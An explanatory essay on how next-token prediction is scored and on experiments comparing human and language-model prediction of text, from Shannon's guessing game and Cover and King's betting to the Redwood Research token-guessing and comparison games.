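# What human next-token prediction experiments reveal about what language models must represent

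## What is next-token prediction, and how is it scored?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each item, or token, that could come next. This task is called next-token prediction, and the large models behind chatbots and coding agents all start by training on it. During training, the model processes a huge amount of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. People can try the task too, by covering the rest of a page, guessing the next word, uncovering it and repeating. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people do worse at it than even small models.

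It is debatable whether a model that predicts text better than people do must understand the people who wrote it. One argument that it must is that what a person writes next depends on what that person believes and wants. But one could also argue that most of any text follows from spelling, grammar and topic, so a model could win on those while understanding people very poorly. The answer depends partly on what a prediction score measures, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

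### Tokens and context

Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word is usually one token, including the space before it, while an unusual surname may take three or four. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that pieces are practical because small tokens, down to single letters, can spell out any word, so no text contains an item outside the vocabulary.

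The context is the text before the token being predicted. A predictor can use only this text and what it learned earlier.

### One sentence scored by hand

Suppose a story begins "The doorbell rang." and continues "Maria hid the letter." The second sentence has five tokens, counting the full stop. Each probability below is an invented example of what a predictor might give to the actual next token after seeing only the text before it.

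| Actual token | Predictor's first guess | Probability of the actual token | Surprisal in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | She | 1/8 | 3 |
| hid | opened | 1/64 | 6 |
| the | the | 1/2 | 1 |
| letter | money | 1/16 | 4 |
| . | . | 1/2 | 1 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token given probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

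The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average surprisal per token, and lower is better. Here it is (3 + 6 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2³ = 8, so the predictor was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the first guess is right. The predictor guessed "the" and the full stop correctly, which is two out of five, or 40%.

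The score uses logarithms because they turn products of probabilities into sums. The probability of the whole sentence, given the context, is the product of the five probabilities in the table, or 1 in 32,768. In logarithms, that product becomes a sum of 15 bits. Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity without logarithms, as one over the probability of the text, with a root taken to adjust for its length. For this sentence, that is the fifth root of 32,768, which is again 8.

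The 15 bits can also be read as a storage size. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token's surprisal is the fewest bits that can store it for somebody who has the same predictor. Stored as plain text, at eight bits a character, Maria's sentence would take 176 bits, counting the space before each word. Better prediction therefore allows smaller files, and researchers often treat a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

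Perplexity can also be used to measure how much context helps prediction. Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The first used only the overall frequency of each word and had a perplexity of 962. The second took the previous word into account and had a perplexity of 170, and the third took the previous two words into account and had a perplexity of 109.

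### What top-1 accuracy misses

A second predictor could have the same first guesses but give the five actual tokens probabilities of 1/64, 1/1,024, 1/2, 1/128 and 1/2. The surprisals are then 6, 10, 1, 7 and 1 bits, so the loss is 5 bits and the perplexity is 32. Top-1 accuracy is still 40%. The two losses differ only because the predictors gave different probabilities to the tokens that neither guessed. For example, the second gave "hid" a much lower probability than the first did.

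Real measurements show something similar. Shlegeris and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model, on passages from its training data and on held-out passages, which were kept out of training. Top-1 accuracy was practically the same, 54.5% and 54.7%, but perplexity was 12.9 on the training passages and 17.8 on the held-out ones. The second perplexity figure has a wide margin (plus or minus 7.8), so the difference is more an illustration than a finding. Still, a model can score well on a training passage because it has memorized it, so a fair test needs held-out text.

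A confident wrong prediction can raise the loss without limit. If a predictor gives probability zero to a token that then appears, the surprisal is infinite, and so are the loss and perplexity for the whole text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite no matter how capable it was at everything else.

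Loss is the better score for models because it uses the model's probabilities and not only its top guess, and because models are trained to minimize it. It is hard to measure for people, since nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token of a newspaper article. Asking people for a single best guess is much easier, which is why much of the human evidence is about top-1 accuracy, even though this leaves out how likely they thought each token was.

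### The floor under the loss

No predictor can bring its loss on ordinary text to zero. Jurafsky and Martin explain why with an example borrowed from horse racing. A gambler chooses among eight horses, backing the first horse half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, the fourth a sixteenth, and each of the other four one time in 64. Someone who predicts the next bet using these exact probabilities will have an average surprisal of 2 bits. This is the entropy of the gambler's choice, the loss of a perfect predictor. A person who knows nothing about the gambler and gives each horse a probability of 1/8 will have a loss of 3 bits. The extra bit is the excess loss, which measures what this person doesn't know about the gambler.

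The split is exact. Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) for the predictor's probability. Then

loss = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy, which depends only on the true distribution. The second is the excess loss, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the true ones. For text, we also average both terms over contexts.

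In words, the floor is above zero because the context leaves things open. After "The doorbell rang." one writer has Maria hide a letter and another has the dog bark, and nothing on the page so far settles which. The best a predictor can do is give each continuation its proper share. Even the person who knows the gambler perfectly will name the right horse only half the time. (Jurafsky and Martin do at one point describe a perfect language model as one that gives probability 1 to every next word. That could be true only of a text in which the writer had no choices left.)

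More context reduces the lowest average loss a predictor can achieve. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English, partly from a human subject's guesses. He put it at about 4 bits per letter for a reader who knows none of the preceding letters, and between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for one who knows the last hundred.

That range is wide, and the true distribution of English is unknown, so we can't measure a model's excess loss directly. But we can compare two predictors without knowing the entropy. If they predict the same text from the same context, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. This is enough to show that a model predicts better than a person, but we would need to know the entropy to show that either is close to perfect.

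### Converting between units

Shannon worked in bits per character, while modern papers mostly report perplexity per token. Multiplying bits per character by the average number of characters per token gives the loss in bits per token, and raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity. At 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is 2.7 to 5.85 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 6.5 to 58.

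This conversion is a rough guide, because any error ends up in an exponent. With 4 characters per token, the same bounds would give 5 to 37. Shannon's alphabet also had only 27 symbols, the letters and the space, while web text has many capitals, digits and punctuation marks.

Perplexity per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose a different vocabulary splits "letter" into two tokens, and the sentence about Maria still has a total surprisal of 15 bits. Over six tokens, that is 2.5 bits each and a perplexity of 5.7, down from 8, although the predictions are no better. Jurafsky and Martin therefore say that perplexity should be compared only between models with identical vocabularies. Bits per character avoids this problem because the sentence has 22 characters, and so 0.68 bits per character, however it is split. Ivanov made this kind of correction before comparing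 19 models.

The base of the logarithm varies too. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the log-perplexity in OpenAI's recent figures with natural logarithms, and multiplying such a value by 1.44 converts it to bits. Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and values now below 0.8. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to less than 2.3. These numbers are much lower than GPT-Neo's because the test text is OpenAI's own program code, which is far more regular than prose, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

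The trend within the series is more informative. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the series may not correct for the new token vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. But that change came in 2024, so it could hardly explain a steeper fall in 2026.

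### Base models and post-training

All of this applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only on prediction. The products people use have also been through post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the main part of post-training, reinforcement learning, as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers instead of scoring each token against a text that somebody wrote.

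Post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting text written by others. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human preferences between answers. The post-trained versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text tested, even on chats with assistants, which resemble the text they were trained to produce. Further prediction training on the test domains did not close the gap. However, the post-trained models were better at predicting their own output. When they continued it, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that to write a long, coherent answer, a model must be able to predict roughly where the answer is going, and so it concentrates on text it can predict.

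Base models are therefore the right models to compare with people on next-token prediction, and a chatbot's poor score would be little evidence that language models predict badly. But a base model's loss does not determine what the finished product can do. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal loss after prediction training but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

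### Social and situational modelling

"Understanding the people who wrote the text" is too vague to test, so it helps to separate two abilities. One of these, social modelling, means tracking what authors, characters and readers believe, want and hide. Suppose that later in Maria's story her husband comes in and asks whether there was any post, and she answers with one word. A predictor that has tracked what she is hiding, and the fact that he hasn't seen it, will put most of its probability on "No".

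Situational modelling means tracking the circumstances a text describes and those in which someone wrote it. For example, if a notice on a shop door reads "Closed for Christmas. We reopen on 2", the next word is almost certainly "January". A reader can predict this by picturing a shopkeeper putting up the notice in late December. A program might also predict it by counting how often "January" appears shortly after "Christmas" and a small number. If both give "January" the same probability, their surprisal is the same, so the score doesn't show which of them modelled the situation.

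## How has human prediction of text been measured?

People can't list a probability for every possible token, so researchers who want to score human predictions have to infer the probabilities from tasks people can do. They have counted guesses, taken bets and pooled one-word answers from large groups. These methods measure slightly different things, and their errors are not all in the same direction.

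### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon simplified the problem by having his subject predict characters from his 27-character alphabet instead of words. The subject saw the beginning of a text and guessed the next character until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses, and the subject went on to the next character with all the preceding text in view. In one run of 102 characters, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only eight times. In a simpler version with one guess per character, most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

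Guess counts can be used to estimate the entropy of a text because they contain the same information as the text. If the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order, the twin could rebuild the text from the counts alone. Wherever the count is 3, for example, the twin's third guess is the right character. The counts therefore have the same entropy as the text, but they are easier to analyse because most of them are 1s.

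Write qᵢ for the share of characters that the subject gets on guess number i. Shannon proved that the entropy per character, H, lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Suppose a subject gets three quarters of the characters on the first guess and the rest on the second. The upper bound on the entropy is then 0.81 bits per character and the lower bound is 0.5. Two different texts could produce these counts. In one, every character is a choice between two letters with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. In the other, half of the characters are certain and the rest are equally likely to be either of two letters. The subject gets all the certain characters and half of the others on the first guess, which is again three quarters of the total, but the entropy is 0.5 bits. Guess counts can't distinguish these texts because they don't record how sure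 the subject was at each position.

For his main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. His subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. The upper bound was still 2.1 bits with 14 preceding letters in view, and it fell further with 100. These are the counts for the 100-letter condition:

| Guess that was right | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
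| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters out of 100 | 80 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Putting these counts straight into the formulas gives a lower bound of 0.65 bits and an upper bound of 1.24. Shannon first smoothed the small counts, which are the least reliable, and published 0.6 and 1.3. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, smoothed the same counts differently and got 0.68 and 1.43. The upper bound therefore varies by almost 0.2 bits depending on how one treats the 13 characters that took more than two guesses.

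Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses. A worse ranking of the letters spreads the counts out and raises the bound, so boredom or ignorance makes English look less predictable than it is. The lower bound is less secure because Shannon proved it only for an ideal guesser, who always tries letters in their true order of probability. A human's misordered guesses raise this bound too, and could in principle lift it above the entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the ideal guesser's bound was far enough below the entropy to offset this increase. But Thomas Cover and R. C. King, who ran their own experiment in 1978, called it a "lower bound to an upper bound" and thought it had limited meaning, as Teahan and Cleary (1996) report in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*.

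Shannon's bounds are on the entropy of English, not on the loss of the person who made the guesses, which is that entropy plus the person's excess loss. The upper bound is the loss of a hypothetical predictor that uses the subject's ranking of letters but gives the first guess the same probability, about 80%, at every position. A real subject knows that a letter in the middle of a long word is nearly certain and the first letter of the next word is not. If we could measure the subject's actual probabilities, their loss might well be lower than 1.3 bits. But it would be higher if the subject were badly calibrated, meaning that letters the subject thought 90% likely occurred much less often than that.

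Mahoney simulated the game with a compression program to estimate where the entropy lies between the bounds. The program produces explicit probabilities, so Mahoney could compare its loss with the bounds from its guess counts. On a Thomas Hardy novel, the loss was 2.06 bits and the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45. As the program improved, its loss moved toward the lower bound. Mahoney concluded that the entropy of English was probably 1.1 bits or less. This estimate is a long extrapolation from a program that used only the last five characters, though later machine results fit it well.

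### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King estimated people's probabilities for the next character by having them gamble. Cover and Thomas (1991) explain the rules in *Elements of Information Theory*. A bettor starts with one unit of capital and divides all of it among the 27 characters. The stake on the character that comes next pays 27 for 1, and the bettor loses the rest. The bettor then divides the new total the same way for the following character, and so on.

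Someone who spreads the money evenly gets back exactly what they staked. Someone who always has half of it on the right character multiplies their capital by 13.5 each time. In general, if bₖ is the fraction that the bettor had on the character that came up at step k, the capital after n characters is

Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

(1/n) log₂ Sₙ = log₂ 27 − loss,

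because the fractions work as probabilities, and their average negative logarithm is the loss. The loss is therefore 4.75 bits minus the number of times the capital doubles per character. For the bettor who always has half on the right character, that is 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit. Since no predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy, the result is an upper bound on the entropy of English.

Cover and King had 12 people bet on 75 characters from the biography Shannon had used. *Elements of Information Theory* gives the result as 1.34 bits per character, which corresponds to one unit of capital growing to about 10⁷⁷. Teahan and Cleary report that individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits and that a weighted combination of all the bets gave 1.25. In a separate test on a psychology book, two people scored 1.26 and 1.30.

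This method depends on people betting in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Doing so gives the fastest long-run growth, but someone trying to maximize the expected payoff of the next bet would put everything on the most likely outcome. Their first miss would leave them with no money and an infinite prediction loss. Mahoney also describes a milder problem, people's tendency to overestimate the probability of unlikely events. Both mistakes raise the loss, so betting tends to overestimate the entropy of English.

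A bettor's poor handling of odds distorts an estimate of the entropy of English, but it belongs in a measure of a human predictor's loss, since a language model also has to put numbers on its predictions. Still, a person could know what Malone was likely to write next and be clumsy at turning that knowledge into 27 stakes. People's sense of difficulty can also be misleading. Shannon's subject found guessing text backwards much harder, yet the first guess was right 66 times, against 70 going forwards.

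Seventy-five characters is also very little text, so Cover and King's 1978 result might have been quite different with another sentence. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, used a method related to file compression to estimate the entropy of five 75-character passages from Jane Austen. The estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits, a spread almost as wide as that among Cover and King's bettors.

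The pooled figure of 1.25 bits is lower than the best individual's 1.29. This can happen because a very low stake on the right character adds a large loss, and averaging the bettors' stakes makes very low ones less common. Suppose one bettor has 1/2 on the right character at one position and 1/8 at the next, and another bettor has the reverse. Each has an average loss of 2 bits per character. Their averaged stake would be 5/16 on the right character both times, for a loss of 1.68 bits. Averaged probabilities can never have a higher loss than the average of the individual losses. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981) repeated the betting experiment in Malay, and a committee again did better than individuals. A model could therefore beat every bettor in a group without beating their pooled score.

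### Shannon's game with hundreds of people

In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out that Shannon's only subject was his wife. Later versions of the game used one to eight people, and their upper bounds ranged from about 1.6 to 3 bits. Ren and colleagues recruited 683 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 172,954 character predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tried Cover and King's betting game, but most participants gave up.

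The participants' first guess was right less than 20% of the time for the first character of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after 100 characters, which is close to what Shannon found. To estimate the entropy with unlimited context, Ren and colleagues fitted a curve that falls towards a floor as the context gets longer, and took the floor as their estimate. It was about 1.4 bits per character when they used everyone's predictions.

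The experiment was large enough for the researchers to test how reliable a smaller one would be. They repeatedly drew random subsets of sessions (one person working through one sentence) and recalculated the estimate. With 100 sessions, the estimate averaged 1.34 bits, and the middle 90% of results ran from 1.12 to 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, it averaged 1.41, and the range was 1.38 to 1.44. Estimates from small samples are noisy, and they are also too low on average because small samples miss rare events that add to the entropy, such as a character that takes 20 guesses. Shannon had 100 observations at each context length, so his upper bound could be too low for his subject, even though a subject's imperfect guessing pushes it up.

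Ren and colleagues based their final estimate of 1.22 bits on only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. They reasoned that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so careless participants should not count. This is partly sensible, but a session could also have few guesses because the sentence was easy, the participant was lucky, or the participant looked the sentence up online, which nobody could prevent.

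A recent experiment in Ukrainian shows how much the selection matters. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, had 184 volunteers play the game on sentences from recent news, starting with 70 characters in view. They first removed 30 sessions with suspiciously good results. The remaining sessions gave an upper bound of 1.83 bits. Dropping the worst half lowered it to 1.38, dropping the worst 65% to 1.20, and dropping the worst 90% to 0.33. Lavreniuk and colleagues chose 65%, partly because unpaid volunteers try less hard than paid workers, and note that their result is very close to Ren and colleagues' 1.22 for English. But the two estimates would not have matched with a different cut-off, so their agreement is weak evidence for either one.

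### The cloze task

People can reasonably keep guessing the next character until they get it right when there are only 27 options. Ren and colleagues note that a single prediction could take thousands of guesses in Chinese or Japanese, which have thousands of characters, and that predicting whole words in English raises the same problem. Psychologists who study reading therefore often use the cloze task. They show many people the same unfinished sentence, ask each person for the next word, and treat the share who give a word as its probability. If 60 out of 100 people complete "Maria hid the" with "letter", that word has a probability of 0.6, or a surprisal of 0.74 bits.

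The share of people who give a word in a cloze test may not match any individual's probability for that word. Suppose 100 people all think "letter" is 60% likely and "key" is 40% likely. Each can give only one word, so if they all give their best guess, "letter" has a share of 100% and looks more predictable than anyone thinks it is. If instead 60 people are certain of "letter" and 40 are certain of "key", the shares are 60% and 40%, although nobody is unsure. Cloze shares measure how much people agree. They match individual uncertainty only if everyone assigns the same probabilities and picks words at random according to them.

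Unlikely words are harder to measure. Suppose a word has a true probability of 1/64, as "hid" did in the earlier example. Even if 40 people answered according to the true probabilities, there would be a 53% chance that none of them wrote it. Its cloze probability would then be zero and its surprisal infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every word's count, but the loss then depends on how much they add. The cloze task is therefore better for showing which words people find predictable than for producing a human loss to compare with a model's. Because the task pools answers, any loss it produced would again describe a group rather than an individual.

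### Machine estimates of the entropy of English

A language model's average loss on new text is also an upper bound on the entropy, and calculating it doesn't require estimating the predictor's probabilities. But for decades, human predictions gave tighter bounds. Teahan and Cleary trained a compression program on Malone's other writing about Jefferson and got 1.49 bits per character on the last chapter of the book Shannon had used. Adding a collection of Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered this to 1.46. On the short passage that Cover and King had used, the program scored 1.73, which was within the range of the individual bettors' scores but much worse than their pooled score.

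Teahan and Cleary thought people had an advantage because they could use meaning and context, which the programs of the time had "no hope of accessing". Kontoyiannis agreed, adding that readers can follow a plot for hundreds of pages and predict how characters will react. He also reported Cover's remark that a computer able to compress text as well as the best human should count as understanding it. That standard makes sense only if a machine couldn't compress text that well without understanding it.

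By 2019, language models had caught up with people at predicting text. Ren and colleagues cite a Transformer-XL score of 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to a 27-character alphabet, which was lower than their own estimate from human predictions. They suggest that part of the reason was context, since the model could use several hundred characters and their estimate relied on at most 70.

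In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at around this length, but the models' losses were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models predicted almost with certainty. One possible explanation is that a long text has a common theme, which a model identifies more precisely with more context. Scheibner and colleagues argue that, if so, the uncertainty that remains once the theme is known must be less than half a bit per character.

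The experiments by Shannon and by Ren and colleagues tracked how human prediction improves with context only up to about 100 characters, and the machine results don't show where estimated entropy stops falling as context grows. It might fall to zero, and Ren and colleagues' human data don't rule that out. It is also doubtful that English has a single entropy. Cover and King argued that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy, and Kontoyiannis's estimates ranged from 0.92 bits for the King James Bible to 2.12 for James Joyce.

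In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 925 Reddit stories. Its loss was 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. They assume 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, and they call this consistent with Shannon's figure of about 1. The table compares these results with the human ones.

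| Source | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon | One person, guessing | Biography | 0.6 to 1.3 (bounds) |
| Cover and King | 12 people, betting | Same biography | 1.25 to 1.34 (combined) |
| Ren and colleagues | Best 1,000 sessions, guessing | *Wall Street Journal* | 1.22 (upper bound) |
| Teahan and Cleary | Compression program | Same biography as Shannon | 1.46 |
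| Scheibner and colleagues | Four models, 100 characters of context | Web pages | Within 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Reddit stories | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues | Best 35% of sessions, guessing | Ukrainian news | 1.20 (upper bound) |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Same Ukrainian news | 0.72 |

Most of these figures come from different texts, and some texts are harder to predict than others. Teahan and Cleary found, for example, that the biography Shannon used took 2.01 bits per character to compress and a Hardy novel took 2.24. The Ukrainian experiment is the closest to a fair comparison because people and models predicted the same sentences, although only the models' version kept capitals and punctuation. The sentences came from articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

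Lavreniuk and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the models have overfitted to news writing, because the models' best scores are close to the human lower bound of 0.60. This is not very convincing, since their formula for the lower bound, Σ qᵢ log₂ i, is looser than Shannon's. In the earlier example, where three quarters of first guesses were right, it gives 0.25 bits and Shannon's gives 0.5. A good model could therefore come close to the bound without overfitting.

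The gap between 1.20 and 0.72 bits also overstates the model's lead over the best sessions, because 1.20 is an upper bound from guess counts and 0.72 is an actual loss. In Mahoney's simulation, the upper bound was 0.39 bits higher than the program's actual loss on the full novel. If the same were true of the Ukrainian volunteers, most of the gap would disappear, although the model would still be far ahead of the full group, whose upper bound was 1.83 bits. A fairer test would estimate people's loss on the same tokens that the models predict. Shlegeris and colleagues attempted this in 2022 by asking people to compare how likely two candidate tokens were.

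## Do language models predict text better than people?

Language models predict ordinary web text much better than people do. Most of the evidence comes from two online games that Shlegeris and colleagues built in 2022, one to measure top-1 accuracy and the other to measure loss. Their first write-up, a LessWrong post titled *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. They made weaker claims in the version they published in 2024, because peer review had exposed problems that affect any attempt to score people at this task.

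### The guessing game

In the first game, a player saw the beginning of a random document from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the next token. The website then showed the right token, and the player guessed the one after it. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and members of a Facebook group who earned $30 an hour.

Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. The 38 people who answered at least 50 times got 30%, so those who quit early did not lower the average much. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, scored 56% in the published paper and 49% in the forum post. The higher figure fits better with the score of about 55% for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a much smaller model, but people were far behind either way. Even fairseq-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player except one. That player made just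 70 guesses, few enough that luck can easily move a score by five percentage points.

Some of the human errors had little to do with language. Players had to guess tokens, and hardly anyone knows where a model's vocabulary cuts words into pieces. One player complained of making many mistakes by leaving out spaces and punctuation. When Fabien Roger looked into this during peer review, it turned out to be a big reason for the low scores, and the gap between people and models shrinks if only whole-word tokens count. (The website also had no way to enter a line break, but the researchers left out the positions where this made the right answer impossible.)

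Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, and their accuracies were 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%. These averages cover all of a player's guesses, so they don't show whether the player improved, but a large improvement would have pulled them well above 30%. Still, people call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years and come from a large pool of competitors, and nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Buck and colleagues thought that some people could learn to beat fairseq-125M reliably, but not much larger models. This is only a guess, though even the best of the seven players would have to gain 24 percentage points to reach GPT-3's 56%.

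The models were also trained on far more text than any person reads. This would be more seriously unfair if they had memorized test passages, but GPT-Neo-1.3B was no more accurate on passages from its training data than on held-out ones, and Roger concluded that the overlap probably had only a small effect. The amount of training text is a good reason to doubt that models learn language more efficiently than people do, and they almost certainly don't, but it isn't a good objection to the claim that they predict better, since training on so much text is how they became good at prediction.

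### The comparison game

The guessing game records only first guesses, so it can't be used to calculate a loss. For the second game, Roger developed a method suggested by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Players read the first part of a document, up to 120 tokens, and then saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Players gave a percentage for how likely they thought one candidate was compared with the other.

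Answers like these are enough to recover a probability. Write h(x) for the player's probability for token x, and t for the token that really came next. Because the player's probabilities add up to 1, dividing them all by h(t) gives

1 / h(t) = Σ h(x) / h(t),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that only "letter", "key" and "money" could follow "Maria hid the", and that a player finds "letter" twice as likely as each of the others. If the real token is "letter", the ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2. The player's probability for "letter" is therefore 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit, although the player never stated it.

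With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for each prompt, nearly all of them about absurd tokens. The researchers used importance sampling instead, which estimates a sum from a random selection of its terms. It selects the terms that are probably large more often than the rest, and then corrects for having done so. Here GPT-2 small made the selection. If it gives token x a probability of g(x), and we draw x according to these probabilities, then

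g(t) / h(t) = the average of [h(x) / h(t)] × [g(t) / g(x)].

The player's surprisal is GPT-2 small's surprisal plus the base-2 logarithm of this average. When the player and the model assign similar probabilities, every term in the average is close to 1, so a few draws give a good estimate.

In the example, suppose GPT-2 small assigns "letter", "key" and "money" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The terms for the three tokens are 1, 1/4 and 1/2, and their average, weighted by how often the model draws each token, is 1/2. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1/2, which is −1, to GPT-2 small's surprisal of 2 bits for "letter" again gives the player a surprisal of 1 bit.

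A player who tries to spot the real token will not report these ratios, because the false candidate comes from GPT-2 small, a fairly good language model, and is often plausible too. For two candidates A and B, the odds that A is the real one are h(A)g(B) to h(B)g(A), where h is the player's probability for a token and g is GPT-2 small's. If the player believes that GPT-2 small's probabilities match their own, the odds are always even, and the best answer to every question is 50%.

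The game therefore used a scoring rule that makes a different answer optimal. A player's score is based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the real token, and a weight multiplies it. If the weight is GPT-2 small's probability for the real token, the expected score is highest when the player's answer p for token A satisfies

p / (1 − p) = [h(A) g(B) g(A)] / [h(B) g(A) g(B)] = h(A) / h(B).

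The model's probabilities cancel, leaving the ratio the researchers wanted. The drawback is that players lose a lot of points for doubting a correct token to which GPT-2 small gave a high probability. One person who answered 30% lost 400 points on a single question and assumed the website was broken. The instructions told players to answer as if the false token had been picked uniformly at random, which leads to the same ratios. But some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the method works only if they answered as instructed.

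One practice question shows why the task was hard for players. It begins with a news story from Maggie Valley about flying squirrels and stops at "The marketing director for the". The candidates for the next token are "Prairie" and "Hay". Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, North Carolina, so "Hay" is probably the first piece of "Haywood". To see this, a player has to know some local geography and realize that a token may be part of a word.

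### How much the comparison game can show

Human perplexity was higher than the models' and above the range that Shannon's bounds imply. The comparison with the models is more reliable than the human figure alone, because people and models were tested on the same questions.

The forum post describes 1,640 comparisons by 19 people who completed a set of 40 questions and 11 who completed a set of 80. The published paper has 54 players. Surprisal varies so much from token to token that using only 120 prompts leaves a wide margin of error, even if the method recovers every player's probabilities perfectly. To check whether a few bad players were responsible for the result, the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, each time without a random half of the players, and people still did worse than the models.

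The forum post's data had only 11 or 19 answers per prompt, which causes a further error. Some terms in the average are very large but rare. For example, a player may find "key" quite likely when GPT-2 small gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The term for "key" is then huge, but the model will draw it only once in a thousand times. A small sample usually misses such terms, so the estimated loss is usually too low. The researchers tried the method on models whose loss they could calculate directly, and found errors of up to about 0.5 bits, or a factor of 1.4 in perplexity, for models that differed a lot from GPT-2 small. This error makes people look better than they are, so it can't explain why they did worse than the models.

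The buttons had the opposite effect, because players could choose only 99%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% and 1%. Somebody who is certain of the right token can answer only 99%, which still makes each rival 1/99 as likely. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those ratios add up to about 505. With unlimited questions, the method would estimate this player's probability for the right token as 1/506, a surprisal of 9 bits. In practice most of the 50,000 rivals never come up, so the error is much smaller, though its size is hard to determine.

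The researchers also calculated how the models would do if they were limited to the same 11 answers. They then rounded both the models' and people's answers to five values, and then to three. This raised the models' perplexity considerably but people's only slightly, which suggests that people had gained little from the finer distinctions.

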